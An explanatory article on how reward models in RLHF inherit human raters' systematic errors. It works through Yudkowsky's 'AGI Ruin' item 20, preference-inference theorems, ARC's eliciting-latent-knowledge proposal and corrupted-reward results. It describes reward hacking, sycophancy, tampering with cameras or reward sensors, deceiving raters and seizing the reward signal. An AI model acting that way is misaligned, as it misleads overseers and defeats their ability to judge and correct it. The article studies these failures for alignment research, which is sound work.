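# Systematic errors of human raters and the rewards learned from them

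## The claim that a faithful copy of human ratings copies human errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Many of the qualities developers want in an answer, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone, are hard to define in code, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The people who score or compare the outputs are called raters. Some of their mistakes recur in the same direction on the same kind of case, and a system that learns to predict the ratings well enough will learn to predict those mistakes too.

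In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this observation to argue that AI will cause a catastrophe. The argument is item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, to kill everyone. It combines two claims, that models learn and exploit their raters' errors and that this ends in catastrophe, and the first can be true without the second.

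### From ratings to a trained model

In the method described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers start with a language model that can already respond to users' questions. They then collect comparisons by showing a rater two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey of the same name for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct.

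Next, developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. This is usually a second language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The standard link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

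If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, developers optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective subtracts a KL penalty, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's new distribution of answers and its original one. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the model may drift far from where it began and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

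RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs code. When a program does the scoring, there is no human rater to make errors, so item 20 has little direct relevance. But Liu and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards work only for outputs that can be objectively verified, and that they do not directly encode helpfulness, safety, tone or style. Another method has an AI model make the comparisons instead of people. This saves a lot of money, but it replaces the raters' biases with those of the AI judge, some of which may well come from human ratings.

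### Three rewards and the gaps between them

The word "reward" covers three quantities here, and much of the confusion about item 20 comes from running them together. The intended reward is the score an output deserves by the standard the developers care about, such as correctness. The rater reward is the score that raters actually give, or would give if someone asked them. The fitted reward is the score that comes out of the reward model, which developers train to predict the rater reward. With u for the intended reward, h for the rater reward and r̂ for the fitted reward, the total error splits in two:

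r̂ − u = (r̂ − h) + (h − u)

The term r̂ − h is the reward model's error in predicting the raters, and h − u is the raters' error in judging by the intended standard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists the absence of both errors among the strong assumptions behind RLHF, namely that reward models faithfully represent what raters prefer and that raters recognize good performance. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

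More data reduces only r̂ − h, the estimation error. According to the statistical theory that Liu and colleagues review, in the simplest Bradley–Terry setting this error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. The estimate converges on h, the scores that generated the ratings. Suppose that the wrong answer to the South African question had come in a polished, assured paragraph and the right one in a hesitant fragment, and that raters with no time to check had chosen the assured paragraph 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores would put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The standard error of that figure would be about 0.22 after 100 comparisons and about 0.02 after 10,000, so the extra data would make the estimate more precise but leave the wrong answer ahead.

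Scarce data can cause errors late in training that look a lot like rater error. During optimization, the language model begins to write answers unlike any that raters compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Liu and colleagues describe how the optimizer can concentrate on exactly those regions where the fitted reward is too high. In principle, a simple way to tell the two problems apart is to show the new answers to the raters. If the raters mark them down, the fault was in the fit, and the new ratings will repair it. If the raters score bad answers as highly as the reward model does, the fault is in the ratings, and collecting more of them will reinforce it.

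### Why a larger panel of raters can make things worse

Random errors average out because they have no consistent direction. If nine raters judge independently, each with a 20% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority is wrong only when at least five of them err, which by the binomial formula happens about 2% of the time. With 99 such raters it practically never happens. But voting magnifies whichever tendency the individual raters have, so if each prefers a confident wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 90% of cases with nine raters and in more than 99.9% with 99.

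Jury theorems go back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who concluded in 1785 that the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why these assumptions seldom hold together. Even voters who never speak to one another share evidence, language, concepts and working conditions, and these common causes push their errors in the same direction. Considering only cases in which the common causes are fixed can restore independence, but some of those cases will be misleading, and in them each voter is more likely wrong than right.

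In a more realistic version of the theorem, therefore, a large group is right only as often as the facts are favourable (neutral cases count half). If 95% of prompts are of a kind that raters judge well and 5% are of a kind that misleads them, an enormous panel will be right on the 95% and wrong on the 5%. A reward signal with 95% accuracy is good enough for many purposes, but the remaining errors are concentrated in one recognizable kind of case, and an optimizer can learn to produce more of that kind.

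The usual mathematics of RLHF leaves little room for systematic errors. The Bradley–Terry model allows raters to choose the worse answer, but it treats such choices as noise around a true score, so the better answer should still win more than half the time. Liu and colleagues review refinements that give each rater a reliability parameter β, which multiplies the difference in scores. A small positive β describes a careless rater whose choices are close to coin tosses. It cannot describe a careful rater who is reliably misled by confident prose but dependable on everything else. A separate mathematical literature covers whether richer models could recover the intended reward from the ratings alone.

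### Item 20, premise by premise

Yudkowsky calls human operators "fallible, breakable, and manipulable". He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a function learned faithfully from their feedback is, judged from outside, "an unfaithful description of human preferences". He claims that it kills the operators to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators". The "referent" is presumably whatever the rewards measure, which on his account is what raters approve of, errors included. He adds that this is a fact about the environment rather than about any particular optimizer, because "the best predictive explanation for human answers is one that predicts the systematic errors".

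Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Raters err systematically.
2. The best predictor of their ratings predicts those errors.
3. A perfect fit to the ratings therefore scores some bad outputs above good ones.
4. Maximizing that fit perfectly is lethal.

Hardly anyone would dispute the bare empirical claim that human raters err systematically. The size of the errors and the kind of task on which they occur matter more.

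The claim about the best predictor is nearly true by definition if "best" means most accurate with unlimited data. In the 70% example, a reward model that followed correctness and gave the right answer an 80% chance of winning would have an average log loss (the penalty that training minimizes) of about 1.19 per comparison. Training therefore favours a reward model that has learned the raters' bias towards confident answers, which lowers the loss to 0.61.

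Real reward models, though, see limited data and start with a great deal of prior learning. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe how this might keep them from copying some rater errors. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first. If a model has already learned some notion of correctness, "the raters want correct answers" might be the simplest account of the ratings, and the model might not learn the exceptions. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's faulty labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. They think the errors that persist are those where a simple but undesirable rule explains much of the feedback, such as sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

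This makes Yudkowsky's phrase "compactly describable" more important than it first seems. Memorizing an idiosyncratic mistake adds as much complexity to a model as it removes in prediction error, so a model biased toward simple rules will tend not to learn it. A mistake that can be described in half a line ("prefers the answer that sounds sure") adds almost no complexity and improves predictions on thousands of comparisons. So the hopeful reading and item 20 can both be right, about different errors. How much human misjudgement is compactly describable remains an open question.

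If raters err systematically and the reward model fits their errors, the third premise follows almost by definition. The premise does not establish how bad the favoured outputs are. A reward model that overrates confident prose will give high scores to some wrong answers about presidents, but nothing in the argument so far implies that those answers are dangerous.

The argument predicts danger only because of its fourth premise, which Yudkowsky asserts in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* without deriving it. The premise assumes that catastrophic outputs are among those raters would score highest, and that the system is capable enough to find such outputs and carry them out. Yudkowsky argues for parts of this elsewhere in the list. In item 29 he claims that people cannot inspect an AGI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world that nobody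 fully understands. In item 3 he claims that a failure at a dangerous level of capability leaves no survivors to try again. A reader can accept the first three premises but not the fourth, on the view that the highest-rated outputs would be long, flattering and somewhat wrong, which would make for an irritating product. Experiments on today's models can test the first three premises directly but offer at most hints about the fourth.

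### A failure of the objective

Alignment researchers call this sort of problem an outer alignment failure, meaning that the training objective is not what the developers want, even if a system pursues it perfectly. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished outer from inner alignment. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. The inner alignment problem arises when the trained system is itself an optimizer with its own objective, and it is to close the gap between that objective and the training objective. Harris and colleagues apply the term "outer alignment failure" directly to faulty feedback from raters and automated judges.

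Strictly, a reward model trained on too little data also produces an outer alignment failure, since developers optimize against r̂ and r̂ differs from u. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the part of this difference that no improvement in the reward model can remove. Even if r̂ equals h exactly, h − u remains in full.

Several items near item 20 in *AGI Ruin* resemble it, and both critics and defenders can easily confuse them. In item 16, which is about inner alignment, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact objective need not produce a system that pursues that objective in new surroundings. His example is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced creatures who use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it may head for red objects instead.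 The reward in that example was correct but the agent learned something else, whereas under item 20 the agent learns a faulty reward exactly.

Item 18 concerns outputs that interfere with the rating process. A system can obtain a high rating by deceiving or corrupting the people who give it, or by replacing them with something else that sends the same signal. The distinction from item 20 is not sharp, since an answer that wins approval by sounding sure has in some sense fooled the rater. A workable test is whether the output has changed the process that produces the rating. In the plain case of item 20, the process is unchanged, and an honest rater applies the usual habits of judgement to the answer and gives the wrong score.

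In item 19, Yudkowsky claims that there is no known way to aim a system at things in the world rather than at its sense data and reward signal, so a powerful enough system would do best by seizing control of the reward button. In item 20, he assumes for the sake of argument that the aiming has worked and the system cares about what raters really think, but it still inherits their mistakes.

Item 20 describes what would follow if a system perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rater reward. It does not predict that training will produce such a system, and item 16 gives Yudkowsky's reasons to expect otherwise. Together, the two items imply that RLHF probably will not instil the objective it trains on, and that succeeding would also be fatal.

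Some critics think this objects to a plan that nobody needs to follow. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, criticized the whole strategy of capturing what we want in a loss function and then getting an AI to care only about optimizing it. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes his essay as arguing that each step of the strategy involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a rating signal could be full of systematic errors and still help produce a system with decent aims, because the system would not have to maximize the signal.

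Yudkowsky also limits the claim in the preamble to the list, where he says that none of its difficulties is impossible to solve in principle and that people could solve them with a hundred years and unlimited retries. So he can accept that developers will find and correct rater errors, as advocates of repeated correction expect, but he claims that the corrections will not be complete by the first time it matters.

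## Theory: whether ratings alone can separate errors from preferences

A model can predict a mistake without treating it as a preference. Suppose that raters want correct answers but tend to mistake confident prose for correctness. A model that represents both facts will predict their ratings, including the mistakes, exactly as well as a model in which raters simply like confident prose. Both models satisfy the premise in item 20 that the best predictor of the ratings predicts the errors. But developers could extract the preference for correct answers from the first model and train on that alone, and the errors would then earn no reward. To do this, they would need some way to tell which part of a rater's behaviour is the mistake.

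### With unlimited data

Paul Christiano examined the problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He considered systems that infer what a user wants from what the user says and does, and then help with it. To isolate the difficulty, he assumed unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought this was unsolved in general, and still very hard for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

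The table would include every rating the person would give, under any instructions and with any amount of time to think, as well as their replies to every follow-up question. RLHF uses a tiny sample of such a table, so the sample can't settle anything that the full table leaves undecided.

More data does not help because it only makes a model more accurate, and a perfectly accurate model of a person, Christiano writes, "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a system needs a way to tell which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. A model of the person's mistakes supplies that information, so he considers it "the main affair". The error models he found in use were very simple, such as random noise in the observations or random choice that favours better actions. The Bradley–Terry model is of the second kind. Christiano objected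 that people are not rational agents with some noise added, and that specifying how they depart from rationality is probably no easier than modelling their behaviour completely.

He made an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. He thought inferring goals from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. By the same reasoning, a noise model might work for raters who check short factual answers but fail for raters who judge business plans.

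### Opposite wishes behind the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a set of formal results about this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions. Their argument also applies to ratings, because giving a rating is an action.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p turns that reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. The behaviour is a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π in full, an assumption that favours the observer.

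Even then, every possible reward is compatible with the behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Three pairs show how bad this is. Let R_π be the reward that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Then π results from each of these:

- a rational planner, which takes the action with the highest reward, combined with R_π;
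- an anti-rational planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, combined with −R_π;
- an indifferent planner, which produces π regardless, combined with a reward of zero everywhere.

Suppose a rater picks the confident wrong answer about the South African president. On the rational account, the wrong answer is worth 1 to her and the correct one 0, and she picks the better one. On the anti-rational account, the wrong answer is worth −1 and the correct one 0, and she picks the worse one. On the indifferent account, both answers are worth 0 to her. More ratings from her will not show which account is right, because all three predict every rating she could give.

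Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob is betting confidently, though only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These motives are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call, so an observer can't tell from the call alone which one she has. Inspecting the procedure in Alice's head could reveal her motive if the observer knew what its parts stood for. Most people could also infer it by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such inferences already assume a great deal about how others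 think.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change the order of preference. Observing a rational agent in enough different environments removes other ambiguity. The ambiguity between preferences and errors is not harmless, and more observation doesn't remove it, because the policy π already specifies what the person does in every situation.

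### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann show why choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not separate errors from preferences. They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity.

A short program can recover the behaviour from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A short program can also build each of the three pairs above from the behaviour. All three are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation, and a preference for simplicity will never rule them out. Reversing the sign of both components is also a short operation, so for any sensible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) explains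 the same behaviour with almost the same complexity, and simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The "small constant" depends on the programming language, and someone could design a perverse language in which the right pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the three degenerate ones. They argue that a full account of human error has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as irrational,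 both between and within cultures, and sometimes with their own earlier opinions. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair would only be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

Harris and colleagues hope that a neural network's tendency to learn simple functions might keep it from copying some rater errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this tendency is not enough by itself. The network must also have learned a notion of correctness elsewhere, presumably from the text developers trained it on before it saw any ratings. The theorem does not refute the hope, however, because it concerns exact explanations of all behaviour, and the hope relies on an inexact fit.

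### Adding assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. They write that there is a large space to explore between assuming that people are rational apart from noise, which is false, and assuming only that the explanation is simple, which is too weak. Separating errors from preferences requires what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and where others have made mistakes, and their judgements often agree, so they evidently share many such beliefs.

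Researchers have built systems on assumptions of this kind. Some assume a particular bias, such as short-sightedness or a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards, and infer its strength together with the person's preferences. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a person as a planner with limited foresight who searches a little, acts, and then plans again. Their system can therefore infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a more flexible method, which they call a promising first try. It starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

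Ratings can test some of what these models assume, but they can't show whether raters' preference for confident answers is an error. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 73% of the time when two answers are equally confident, and the confident one 86% of the time when two answers are equally correct. In the Bradley–Terry model, correctness is then worth 1 point and confidence about 1.85, which accounts for the confident wrong answer's 0.85-point lead in the earlier example. An analyst who thinks confidence misleads raters will subtract its 1.85 points, which puts the correct answer ahead by 1. Another analyst, who thinks raters simply enjoy confident prose, will predict exactly the same ratings but keep those points, which leaves the wrong answer ahead.

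So the ratings can show how strongly confidence influences raters, but not whether it should. The analysts also needed to know which answers were correct, which they could not learn from the ratings either. Almost everyone would readily call the influence of confidence in this case an error. But if raters prefer the gentler of two accounts of a frightening diagnosis, it is much less clear whether they have made a mistake or expressed a reasonable preference.

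Raters can be given an hour and access to a library to reconsider their judgements, but comparing the two sets of ratings shows only that the judgements differ. Treating the slower judgement as the true one is an additional assumption, though a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values. More reflection usually helps, but the result can still depend on who presented the issue and how.

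A system with a correct error model could also serve a person's wishes better by preventing the person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann work through a simple case in which the system can replace a person's behaviour with perfect pursuit of the person's own reward, and gains by doing so whenever the person is less than fully rational. They note that their mathematics contains no concept of self-determination that might count against this. Separating errors from preferences would therefore fix the flawed objective in item 20 but give the system no reason to leave people in charge.

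### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from ARC, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for the missing information inside the trained model, which may contain facts that its raters lack. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still seem to show the diamond in place.

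To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training another component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers would train it on easy cases where people can be sure of the right answer, such as when a weak AI operates the vault, and then rely on it in the hard cases.

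Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, so its answers are true. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Wherever people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss. If a convincing fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

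The human simulator and the direct translator tie only if the labels are perfect. When a person mislabels a case, only the human simulator matches the label, so training favours it. Christiano and colleagues quote Yudkowsky making the same point, that the best classifier of the labels "will always pass through" the person who supplies them. He later repeated this claim about best predictors in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*.

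The number of errors needed to make the learning process favour the human simulator depends on how strongly it initially favours the direct translator. Suppose that the direct translator's description is 1,000 bits shorter, that it treats human errors as random noise, and that the human simulator predicts every label exactly. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the direct translator needs about 0.29 extra bits per label to encode the errors, so it loses its advantage after about 3,500 labels. If one label in a million is wrong, the advantage lasts for about 47 million labels. The initial advantage is fixed, but the number of extra bits grows with the data, so with a constant rate of systematic error the learning process eventually favours the human simulator.

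Christiano and colleagues worry more about the tie than about the errors, for which they see several promising remedies. One is a loss function that penalizes an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. This removes the penalty for many arbitrary differences in judgement. However, it assumes that people are seldom sure of a wrong judgement, and confident prose causes this kind of error. Another remedy is to train an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be mistaken, so that people withhold their label when in doubt. This assumes that people recognize a valid objection when they see one. Christiano and colleagues think that error rates as low as one in a billion might be achievable among the labels that remain.

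They also suggest finding the few labels that push the reporter towards simulating people, and checking or discarding them. This works best if the bad labels are rare and the learning process already favours the direct translator. A bias that affects thousands of labels in the same way would not look like a handful of outliers. Ratings alone cannot verify these assumptions. Someone has to know the truth about a sample of cases and compare it with the labels.

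Labels can sometimes come from a person who knows more than the rater. In another of ARC's proposals, a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool human observers, and then labels what really happened. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit one that the observers don't check. A reporter that simulates the observers would then make errors in training, but one that simulates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would not. This second reporter would still miss tampering that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The operator's labels therefore help only to the extent that the dangerous cases resemble tricks that some person can understand.

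One of Christiano and colleagues' checks requires no labels for the hard cases. Suppose that some innocent-looking feature of the actions leads to camera tampering 49% of the time, and that the predictor represents this but people don't know it. The vault stops the thief another 1% of the time, so the video shows a safe diamond about half the time. People who see such a video think that tampering and real success are about equally likely, and that either explanation makes the other unnecessary. The human simulator will therefore report each about 25% of the time, and almost never both. The direct translator will report tampering 49% of the time and success 1% of the time, and its reports of one won't tend to exclude the other. Developers could penalize reporters whose answers show that tendency. Christiano and colleagues do not regard the check as a solution, because a bad reporter could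 start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the tendency disappeared, and they sketch how.

They reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, because they want strategies that will keep working however capable the models become. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy could fail, not that ordinary training would produce that failure. They even find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer.

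### When the observed reward is corrupt

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study what a system can achieve if it never sees the reward its designers intended. In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward u(s), but the system observes h(s) = C_s(u(s)), where C is an unknown corruption function. The corruption can come from sensor faults, software bugs or bad evaluations. In one of their examples, a boat in a racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

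Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, the worst-case regret of every strategy is at least half that of the worst strategy. Regret is the amount of true reward that a system loses compared with one given the true reward function. For each possible world with true reward u(s), there is a mirror world with true reward 1 − u(s), in which a different corruption produces the same observations. The system therefore behaves identically in both, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but its observations can't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

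The theorem is a reason to look for assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues start with a limit on how many states are corrupt. This limit alone is not enough. An ordinary reinforcement learner can still lose nearly everything, because it seeks the highest observed reward, which may be in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues show that a system that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both systems can lose up to 99% of the achievable reward, even if only two of the states really are corrupt. Treating ratings as evidence helps only if the system also knows how they go wrong.

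Richer feedback helps. If the robot can ask a person in the kitchen about the value of showering, it no longer depends on the faulty reading in the shower. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the system can learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, since most of those observations must then be correct. Stories about human life and careful laboratory evaluations can meet this condition in principle, because both can describe states other than the one the system is in. Everitt and colleagues think a mixture of sources is likely to be safest, much as children learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents.

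The proof assumes that corruption depends on the state the system is in when it receives the information, not on what the information is about. This is reasonable for a sensor that fails when wet, but not for a rater who favors confident prose, because that bias depends on the text being rated. Asking for the same evaluation from fifty different states would produce the same mistake fifty times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably require different assumptions. The role of safe states does carry over to raters. An answer key, or an expert who has checked the facts, can correct a shared error, provided that one is available for each kind of case.

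Comparing several kinds of feedback also partly tests the assumption. If people rate an answer highly but their later behaviour suggests they didn't like it, at least one of the two signals is misleading. If the signals agree, both may be right, or they may share an error.

Everitt and colleagues also propose limiting the optimization instead of improving the feedback. A quantilizer picks a state at random from those whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, rather than choosing the state with the highest observed reward. If there are many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. They show that when a fraction f of states is corrupt and high rewards are common, a suitable threshold keeps the regret below 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and about 0.40 if 5% are.

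They tested this on a small grid with one corrupt square, where the observed reward was 1 and the true reward 0. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and averaged a true reward of 0.009. A quantilizer averaged 0.77, although its results varied a lot from run to run. With only one good square, the best quantilizer averaged 0.38 and the one with the highest threshold averaged 0.05. The method therefore assumes that errors are rare among high-scoring outputs. Ratings alone cannot confirm this assumption, because the corrupt square has the highest observed reward on the grid.

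### Choosing well without knowing the reward

A system may not need to identify the true reward if some course of action is good under every plausible reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops this idea. It treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward, and the rewards that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set. Comparisons, demonstrations and other kinds of feedback each shrink this set, but many rewards often remain. According to the paper, most existing methods pick one of them arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward.

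Lazzati and Metelli choose the option whose worst loss, over all rewards in the feasible set, is smallest. If L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, they minimize over x the maximum of L(r, x) over the feasible r. The resulting value is how much could still go wrong. If it is too high, developers need more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

This can help in the confident-prose example. Suppose one candidate reward gives 1 point for correctness and nothing for confidence, while another gives 1 point for correctness and 1.85 for confidence. An answer that is both correct and confident scores highest on both, so the system can choose it without deciding which candidate is true. If the only choices are a hesitant right answer and a confident wrong one, the system should pick the right answer, because it could lose at most 0.85 points that way, whereas it could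 lose 1 point by picking the wrong answer.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli assume throughout. Biased raters can easily make this assumption false. If developers interpret the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, only rewards that favour confidence satisfy the constraints, so the feasible set excludes the candidate reward that counts only correctness.

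The remedy is to interpret the feedback more loosely. Lazzati and Metelli's list of constraints includes one for a demonstrator whose behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most a fixed amount. This allows for mistakes of any form so long as they are small. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar bound on the gap between true and observed reward but declined to use it, because all their examples violate it. A corrupt state can have a high observed reward and be worthless. Developers could estimate the gap from cases with known answers, but they would have to assume that it is no larger in cases where nobody knows the answer.

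Loosening the constraints too far makes the method useless. Suppose the feasible set also includes the twin from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a reward that subtracts 1 point for correctness. The worst-case loss from the confident right answer then rises from 0 to 1 point, the same as for the confident wrong answer, so the method can no longer choose between them.

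## Theory: what happens when a biased reward is optimized

Developers who cannot separate raters' errors from their preferences can still train a model on the fitted reward, errors included. The harm those errors do depends partly on how strongly training optimizes the reward. A bias that barely shows in the ratings may have almost no effect under weak optimization but can dominate the model's answers under strong optimization.

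### How a slight preference grows

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and let r(y) be that answer's fitted reward. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for new probabilities π that maximize

average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β is the price of moving away from the starting model, so a small β means strong optimization. (Statisticians also use the letter for a rater's reliability, which is a separate quantity.) The best possible trade-off has an exact formula:

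π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives a distribution π*. The objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. Practical training algorithms only approximate it.

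The rewards come from the Bradley–Terry model, run backwards. If raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, then

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one 60% of the time. The flattering answer scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.405 points. If the starting model flatters 10% of the time, the odds of flattery are 1 to 9. At β = 1, optimization multiplies these odds by 1.5, and the model flatters about 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model flatters about 86.5% of the time. A model that copied the raters' split would flatter 60% of the time.

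| β | Flattery if the model starts at 10% | Flattery if the model starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.15% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 77% |

The starting rate matters a great deal at moderate strengths, but its effect disappears as β approaches zero. In that limit, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer that the starting model could produce, even if that answer's lead is small and it was rare at first. Yudkowsky's phrase "perfectly maximize" describes this limit.

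### Which way the model drifts

Real answers differ in many ways besides flattery, so a bias in the ratings need not always make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They count an answer as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief that the user's message states or implies. Let g(y) be 1 for such an answer and 0 for any other. For the optimum above, they prove that

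change in the rate of sycophancy = Cov(g(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers and Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over those answers. (Their β is the inverse of this one, so in their formulas a larger β means more optimization.) Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers carry more of this exponential weight, on average, than correcting ones. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate, so a model that almost never agrees with a given falsehood changes little unless the optimization is strong.

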